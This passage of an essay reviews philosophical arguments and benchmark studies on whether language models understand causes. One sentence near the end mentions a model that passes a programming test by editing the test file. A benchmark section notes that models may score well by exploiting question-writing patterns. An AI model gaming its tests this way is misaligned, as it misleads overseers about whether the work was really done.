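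The researchers also trained models on examples of the better behaviour. These models chose tests more critically and succeeded more often in a game like the one with the nexioms. They had learned to explore from records of exploration, as Lampinen and colleagues' agents did from an expert's records.

### Training on the results of one's own actions

A system can also learn by acting throughout training, rather than only choosing tests during a game. Dasgupta and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration of this in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network by reinforcement learning on many small problems, each with its own causal structure. The network learned to choose informative interventions and to use the results in new problems, although nobody had programmed a method for causal reasoning into it. It could also learn to draw causal conclusions from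 observations.

Acting during training does not guarantee such general skill. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier study in which agents trained by reinforcement learning could handle causal structures they had met in training but not new ones. Agents trained by imitation had the same difficulty.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, tested a method for training language models that act as agents, for instance by shopping on a website. Developers often train these models to imitate an expert, but that training doesn't show what happens after other actions. Zhang and colleagues had the model propose alternative actions in the situations the expert had faced, then carried them out and recorded the results. Entering an invalid date, for example, might produce an error message. They then trained the model either to predict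 such results or to use them to explain why the expert's action was better.

Both methods beat imitation in all eight environments and for all three models in the main comparison. The researchers also compared them with two other kinds of training that don't use the results of the model's proposed actions. These are the success rates for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, in an online shop and in a simulated household:

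| Training | Online shop | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Explaining the expert's actions without seeing the results of alternatives | 25.0% | 74.2% |
| Preferring the expert's actions to the model's own proposals | 53.1% | 82.8% |
| Predicting the results of the model's proposals | 58.6% | 85.9% |
| Explaining the expert's actions after seeing those results | 58.2% | 85.2% |

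Explanations the model made up without seeing any results hurt performance. Training it to prefer the expert's actions helped a little but soon became unstable, and the table gives the best score before training collapsed. The results of actions therefore seem valuable. In the online shop, the new methods did better with an eighth of the expert's records than imitation did with all of them.

None of these comparisons uses actions proposed by a different model, so they don't show whether the actions had to be the learner's own. The learner's own proposals are likely to be useful because they include the mistakes it tends to make. If a model tends to press the wrong button on a certain page, its own attempts will include that button, but a record of another model's attempts may not. However, a record of another program pressing the same button on the same page would be just as good, because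 training changes a model according to its current weights and the data it receives, and both would be the same whoever pressed the button.

Anyone supplying such records would have to know which mistakes the model was likely to make, and keep up as training changed them. Letting the model act is usually the simplest way to track those mistakes. Zhang and colleagues did this only once, using actions the model proposed before the new training. They then continued with reinforcement learning, in which a model can keep discovering its latest mistakes. Models that had started with the new methods still finished ahead of those that had started with imitation alone.

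### Repairing what one can't explain

Some tests hide the rules of a task, so an agent has to discover them by acting. ARC-AGI-3, for example, consists of games without instructions. A player can succeed in such a game without knowing why its moves worked.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) tests agents on simulated networks in which some components affect others, as genes do. Each network has a hidden fault. Agents can disturb the network as they like and see how it responds, and then have to identify the fault and restore the network to normal. The study found that agents could repair networks whose faults they could not explain. Sometimes an agent's own interventions had produced the evidence it needed, but it still failed to reach the right conclusion.

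An agent that acts may still see only some of its results. *CausalGame* (2026) includes a task in which agents design drones but can observe only the ones that survive. Suppose that 100 drones are hit in the engine and 100 in the wing, and that 10 of the first group and 90 of the second return. Nine out of ten damaged survivors have damaged wings, so an agent might strengthen the wings, although engine hits bring down far more drones. Even an agent that designed every drone itself could be misled in this way, like someone who reads only about a drug's successful trials. None of the agents tested in *CausalGame* showed reliable causal thinking.

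## Do language models have causal concepts or only repeat ours?

Some agents can repair a simulated network without being able to explain what was wrong with it. Language models may do the opposite, explaining causes fluently without understanding them, because people have already written the explanations down. To judge whether they understand causes, we need a standard that depends on more than fluency.

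### Three grades of causal understanding

Woodward supplies one. He grades learners by how widely they recognise a causal relation:

- An egocentric learner knows what follows from its own actions, but doesn't connect this with anything that happens when it isn't acting.
- A learner with an agent causal viewpoint recognises that the same relation holds when others act.
- A learner with a fully causal viewpoint recognises that it also holds in nature, when nobody is acting.

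He takes an example from the psychologists Tomasello and Call. An ape sees, for the first time, the wind shake a branch and fruit fall to the ground. If it understands that the moving branch made the fruit fall, it should be able to shake the branch itself. Tomasello and Call thought most primatologists would be astounded to see an ape do this. They suspected that apes are close to being egocentric learners, though other researchers disagree.

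Woodward adds that apes may think in the wrong variables. If an ape knows weight only as the effort of lifting something, it can't use weight to work out whether a pile of boxes will stand. In one series of experiments, apes stacked boxes badly and sometimes pulled out a box that was holding up the others.

In *Introduction to Causation With A Human Face*, which presents a 2021 book, Woodward proposes studying causal reasoning through its role in people's lives and the goals it serves. The grades suit this approach because each lets a learner do more than the one before. An egocentric learner gains nothing from watching somebody else work a machine. An agent causal learner can copy that person, and a fully causal learner can also copy what it sees the wind do.

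Reading and reinforcement learning could supply different parts of a causal concept. Text describes farmers shaking branches and the wind shaking branches in much the same words, so a model could learn that the two have the same effect. Pretraining gives the model no actions of its own to compare with the farmer's, but reinforcement learning does, because the model acts and the results affect its training. But a system trained only by reinforcement learning might remain egocentric. If it always pressed a button itself, it would never need to learn that a falling branch could press the button too.

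A language model therefore encounters these relations in a different order from an animal, which starts with its own acts and has to extend what it learns to others and to nature. The model starts with everyone else's acts and has to recognise its own outputs as acts of the same kind. Strictly, a model that had only read could not have a fully causal viewpoint, because Woodward defines this as recognising elsewhere the same relationship that one exploits in one's own interventions. Like Dummett's tree, it would lack only interventions of its own.

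### Repeating causal facts

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models only recite causal facts that people have written down. One of their examples is the correlation between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel prizes it wins, which they attribute to wealth.

Suppose half of all countries are rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate with probability ½ and, independently, wins many prizes with probability ½. Poor countries do neither. A quarter of all countries then win many prizes, but half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate do. Making a country eat more chocolate would leave its chance of winning many prizes at ¼. Someone can't be sure of this from the national statistics alone, but can work it out immediately after reading that wealth explains both.

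Zečević and colleagues describe a "loop hole" in the theorem that observational data can't settle causal questions without causal assumptions, which is that data made up of sentences may contain those assumptions. They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when the answer was in its training text and repeating it reduced its training error. They concede that parts of this conjecture are probably infeasible to check, since that would require tracing where the causal facts in the training text came from.

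The conjecture is the weakest premise in Zečević and colleagues' argument. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network answered counterfactual questions about causal models for which its training text contained no such answers. Zečević and colleagues' own tests included six questions about imaginary things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, such as whether the first causes the third if the first causes the second and the second causes the third. GPT-3 got none of the six right and GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4 may have learned the general rule from a book, but applying a rule to new cases is more than repeating an answer.

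Zečević and colleagues also assume that reading a causal fact is not a way of understanding it. They say that a learner who infers from measurements that altitude affects temperature has what we mean by understanding, while one who reads it in an encyclopaedia does not. By this standard, few people understand that smoking causes cancer, since hardly anyone has studied the evidence, let alone collected it. They even remark that where a model got a causal fact doesn't affect whether the model counts as "causal" with respect to a question.

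Sceptics can reply that people who learn about smoking from a doctor already know what it is for one thing to cause another. This seems right, and it limits what the comparison with people can show. People learn most causal facts from others, but it doesn't follow that anyone could learn the concept of cause that way.

### Can prediction teach a model what "making" is?

The philosopher L. A. Paul and the psychologist Ilker Yildirim think it might be possible for language models to have causal concepts. In *From task structures to world models* (2023), they credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", the ability to work out what task a text poses and complete it. They contrast this with "worldly knowledge", which draws on an internal model of how things in the world affect one another.

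In one test, GPT-4 was asked ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When the words were changed to "sphere" and "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. A system that pictured the objects would have given the same answer with either pair of words. Current models are much better, but changing the words while keeping the physics the same is still a good test.

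They suggest that a language model could acquire knowledge of the world through compression. Its weights can't hold all of its training text, so it has to find shorter ways to represent the text's contents. A table of a falling ball's position at a million moments takes far more room than the law that describes its fall. People write what they do about balls partly because of how balls behave, so a model that compressed their writing well enough might recover some physics.

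Yildirim and Paul admit that this involves "a leap of faith". The network that learned to represent an Othello board is encouraging, but it needed over a million training examples for a board of 64 squares, and each square had its own symbol. Physical situations aren't already divided into symbols. In one study, the similarities between colours in a language model had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the similarities people perceive. Yildirim and Paul expect most models to have partial worldly knowledge at best, though they think that is enough for most tasks.

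Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, reply that no amount of prediction can yield the notion of making something happen. They imagine someone who sees coloured lights on a wall, always in the order green, yellow, red. She can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces them or what would change them. According to Goddu and colleagues, people get the concept of cause from their own and others' goal-directed actions.

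The argument's weakest premise is that a learner that predicts receives only observations like these. Suppose the woman also has a diary kept by the previous tenant. On some days the tenant drew the curtains, and the colours disappeared from the wall while the traffic kept following the light. On other days an engineer switched off the light, so the colours disappeared and the traffic became chaotic. To predict what comes next in the diary, she has to distinguish the tenant's actions from the engineer's and know what each affects. A language model's training text contains many records of such interventions.

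Goddu and colleagues could say that the diary makes sense to her only because she has drawn curtains herself. But the evidence about children doesn't settle this acquisition claim, and Goddu and colleagues themselves include other people's actions among the sources of the concept.

Goddu and colleagues also object that a language model is a tool. A map doesn't know the way home, and in their view a language model performs our tasks and has none of its own. But serving someone else's purposes doesn't prevent learning. Farmers breed and train sheepdogs to do farm work, and the dogs still learn which way sheep run when approached from the left. Goddu and colleagues might answer that a dog also has needs of its own. That difference would be a good reason to doubt that a language model cares about causes, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can represent them.

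In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) gives a more detailed account of how prediction could reveal causes. He argues that training a language model amounts to applying the method of difference, which scientists have used for centuries. For example, someone who wants to know which switch controls a light can flip one switch and leave the others alone. If the light changes, that switch affects it. Flipping two switches at once wouldn't show which one was responsible.

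In a language model, the preceding words take the place of the switches and the next word takes the place of the light. For example, the next word is likely to be "Hund" if a sentence about translation contains both "dog" and "German". A single unit in a network can represent this combination by calculating

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

where x₁ is 1 if "dog" is present and 0 otherwise, and x₂ does the same for "German". The result is 1 only if both words are there. Pietsch points out that developers remove duplicate passages and mix text from many sources. This would be odd if models learned by counting repetitions, but it suits a method that depends on variety.

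However, a word can make a difference to the next word even if the event it describes doesn't cause the next event. In a diary that says the barometer fell and by evening there was a storm, changing "fell" to "rose" would make "storm" a worse prediction, though barometers don't cause storms. Pietsch says that the structure a model finds in text will match the world if developers choose the text well. For the barometer, that means including text in which people move the needle by hand. His account helps explain how a model could learn from reports of experiments, but it doesn't show that the method of difference can find causes in text that reports only observations.

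### "No Causes in, No Causes out"

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, presents the most systematic argument against causal understanding in language models. It relies on three premises, which he takes from Pearl:

1. No system, human or machine, can learn what causes what from correlations alone unless it starts with some causal assumptions.
2. Language models learn only from correlations.
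3. Standard language models don't start with any causal assumptions.

His example comes from church records in Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71 per cent more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it during the previous month. The economists who studied the records think this is because people pray during droughts, and droughts in that region tend to end in rain. The correlation alone fits both this explanation and the idea that prayer causes rain.

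Tiehen argues that if language models can't understand causes, they can't understand minds either, because part of what makes something a pain or a belief is what causes it and what it causes. He concludes that they can't make assertions, since to assert something is to intend to affect what somebody believes. He accepts that they would be equally unable to understand how physical objects behave. He acknowledges that Pearl's view is controversial, but mostly assumes it to work out what follows.

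The second premise is the weakest. The church records contain only correlations, but Tiehen's article also states that droughts cause the prayers and the rain, and that praying for a softball match to be rained off would not work. A model trained on the article therefore receives causal claims as well as the figure of 71 per cent. This makes the two sceptical arguments hard to combine, since Zečević and colleagues think that models answer causal questions correctly because their training text contains causal knowledge.

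One reply could draw on Tiehen, who notes that one could teach a machine the word "pain" by defining it as whatever is caused by bodily damage and in turn causes anxiety, but only if the machine already understood "causes". Perhaps a model that reads that droughts cause rain learns only how to use an empty word, as in Harnad's dictionary problem.

A language model learns the word "causes" from millions of accounts of people doing one thing to get another, or removing one thing to stop another, rather than from a definition. If it learns to infer from "X causes Y" that changing X would change Y, and doesn't infer this from "X predicts Y", it uses "causes" the way interventionists think people do. It may still lack whatever grounding comes from acting. Tiehen's argument doesn't show that this grounding is necessary, because Pearl's premise is about which data support which conclusions, not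 what gives words their meaning.

### Causal questions with invented words

Researchers test whether models make the right causal inferences by asking about systems they can't have read about. In an early example, *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues named variables with random letters. They might tell a model that A causes B, then say that somebody has set B directly, and ask whether changing A would still change B. The right answer is no, because after the intervention B no longer depends on A. They counted an answer only if the model had also been right about how A and B were related before the intervention.

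In eight versions of this task, GPT-4-turbo scored between 93 and 100 per cent, while LLaMA-2 scored between 16 and 69. The GPT models did about as well when the variables had familiar names and the intervention contradicted a fact they had probably memorised. These models are now obsolete, but the results already made it hard to argue that language models could only recite what they had memorised.

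A larger test, CLadder, has become a standard one. *CRAwDAD* (2025) describes its 10,112 questions about correlations, interventions and counterfactuals. Some use invented words, so that a model may read that "zory affects gwet". GPT-4 originally got about two thirds of the answers right. In October 2026, *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reported results for newly generated questions of the same kinds, including these for GPT-5.2:

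| Type of question | Answering directly | With medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 94.2% | 99.6% |
| Correlation | 66.6% | 94.1% |
| Counterfactual | 62.2% | 88.9% |
| Collider bias | 50.7% | 58.6% |
| All questions | 76.3% | 91.7% |

The answers are yes or no, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The model did very well on questions about interventions but barely better than chance on questions about collider bias. An example of collider bias is thinking that an empty fuel tank affects the battery, or the reverse, because the two are correlated among cars that won't start.

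The high scores may not measure causal reasoning. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* found that removing text critical to the reasoning barely changed the scores. Random forests, which are simple statistical programs that look for patterns in the questions, also did well. The models have probably learned patterns in how a program writes the questions, which they can exploit even when invented words prevent them from recalling a fact about smoking.

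*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that tests like CLadder give the model all the information it needs and check whether it calculates correctly. They don't check whether it can tell when the evidence is too weak for any causal conclusion, as it often is in practice.

Tests of research skills come closer to this. In *InterveneBench* (2026), models choose how to study the effects of real policies, for example by comparing changes in places that a policy affected with changes in places it didn't. GPT-5.1 chose the right type of method in 38 of 74 cases, a count calculated from the published percentages. The newer *CausalDS* (2026) tests agents that analyse data. GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96.1 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 83.6 to 99.2, while the older GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 81.0 per cent. The two tests are too different to measure progress between them,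 but the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 on *CausalDS* suggests that progress has been fast.

Models still seem better at recognising causes than at working out what would happen if something changed. *CCRV-Bench* (2026) found that models that interpret pictures, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reliably identified causal relations already visible in an image but were less reliable at predicting the result of an intervention. A model that had only learned to describe causes would show this pattern, but so would a person who found prediction harder.

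### Moving shapes and firing neurons

In an interactive test, a model has to produce some of the evidence itself. *CausalLink* (Feng and Rudzicz, 2025) puts models in an imaginary world where one shape's movement can make another shape move. A model can start or stop a shape's movement, and then has to answer a question such as whether the triangle's movement makes the square move. Nothing on the internet describes how these shapes affect each other, so the model can't answer by repeating text from its training data.

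GPT-4o was right in 90.4 per cent of 84 cases with two or three shapes, and Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter model, was right in 95.2 per cent. Small models mostly answered that there was no causal relation. Feng and Rudzicz then gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash worlds of four to seven shapes, all moving at the start. Both did worse as the number of shapes grew, and GPT-4o fell below chance.

Feng and Rudzicz suggest that the models may lack genuine causal reasoning, because adding shapes doesn't require a new kind of reasoning. But GPT-4o may have understood what a cause is and still experimented carelessly. Causes are easy to miss when there are more shapes. If the triangle and the circle both make the square move, holding the triangle still changes nothing, because the circle keeps the square moving. A hasty experimenter would wrongly conclude that the triangle has no effect. The correct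 test is to stop every shape and then move only the triangle.

These models are also out of date. GPT-5 did very well in the nexiom game, but that game had only four objects, so it doesn't show whether newer models would cope with seven moving shapes.

Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, used hard cases from philosophy, presented as diagrams of imaginary neurons that can make one another fire or prevent one another from firing. In one diagram, neuron C makes E fire by way of D. Neuron A would have made E fire by way of B, but C blocks B. Most people say that C caused E to fire and A did not, even though E would have fired without C. A model would get this wrong if it relied on the rule that an effect wouldn't happen without its cause.

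Vervoort and Nikolaev report that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini correctly identified the causes in cases that philosophers still debate. Their test is small, and they present it as an illustration. The models' training data may also have included these debates, since similar diagrams appear throughout the literature. Even so, the result is hard to explain if the models learned only which events usually occur together.

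### What a model represents and what it uses

Right answers can come from many kinds of process, so some philosophers look at what happens inside the model. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that memorising and looking things up can't explain everything language models do, and that some of their behaviour depends on internal representations. He counts an internal state as representing something if it meets four conditions:

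- It carries information about that thing.
- The system can make use of the information.
- Using it allows the system to behave in ways that survive small changes in the circumstances.
- The state plays a part in producing that behaviour.

A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets even when someone uses it to soak up spilled milk. It represents the streets for its owner only if the owner can use it to navigate.

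By this standard, researchers who decode causal relations from a network's activity must also show that altering that activity changes the network's answers, as Butkus and Kriegeskorte did. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* shows why this matters. Agents in a simple grid world sometimes acted badly even when researchers could decode the information the agents needed. Editing an agent's written reasoning greatly changed its preferred action, but editing an internal state that predicted how decisively it would act had much less effect.

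Yetman leaves open whether a language model's representations are concepts, and whether they concern the world or only text, so someone who thinks models merely repeat us could accept his conclusion. But they would still have to explain what a model is repeating when it correctly answers a question about things invented for that question.

### Models that also act

All these sceptical arguments concern systems that learn by predicting text. Leading models now also learn by acting, which affects each argument differently.

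A model that deletes a line of code and finds that the program no longer crashes has made a measurement, not recited a fact, and Zečević and colleagues consider measurement a route to understanding. They expected a model given further training simply to repeat causal facts from the new data instead of the old. But they had in mind datasets that people had chosen for a particular task, not the results of the model's own actions.

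Tiehen's second premise is plainly false for this part of the training. In a common method, the model tries the same problem several times, with some randomness in its choices, and the training reinforces the attempts that turn out best. This works like a small experiment. His first premise still holds, but the training procedure supplies the causal assumption that premise requires. It treats the model's choices as interventions, just as the robot with the button and the lamp treated its own.

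Goddu and colleagues can no longer object that the model only predicts, because reinforcement learning trains it on the connection between its actions and their outcomes. They say that "instrumental knowledge" properly means what humans and animals learn about that connection. They could still deny that a language model really acts, since people set its tasks and decide what counts as success. But that objection would be about whether a machine can be an agent, rather than what it can learn from its data.

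Acting doesn't guarantee that a model learns from what it sees. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) studied agents that kept a false belief about their surroundings after observing something that contradicted it. This happened both with agents trained by imitation and with agents trained by reinforcement learning. Both kinds succeeded much more often when told the true state of the environment, which shows that they could reason well enough from the facts but had failed to learn them from observation.

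Training of this kind may also produce merely egocentric knowledge. A model that learns to pass a programming test by editing the test file has discovered a real cause of high scores, but it may not have learned anything about why programs crash. Scores on causal tests don't help here, because the newest models have learned from both text and their own actions, and the tests don't show which kind of training produced which answer.

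Woodward's grades suggest a better test, which is whether a model can use what it learns by observation to guide its own actions. Suppose an agent reads in a server's log that a power cut happened to clear a fault, and later restarts the server to clear the same fault. Tomasello and Call doubted that an ape would make a similar step, from seeing the wind shake fruit off a branch to shaking the branch itself. But the internet is full of advice to restart computers, so the agent may only be following that advice.

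A fairer test would use an invented machine that no text describes. One copy of a model could operate the machine, then predict what would happen if a gust of wind moved one of its levers. Another copy could read a record of the wind moving the levers, then try to operate the machine. An egocentric learner, which understands only the effects of its own actions, should fail the first task. A learner that can only talk about causes should fail the second.
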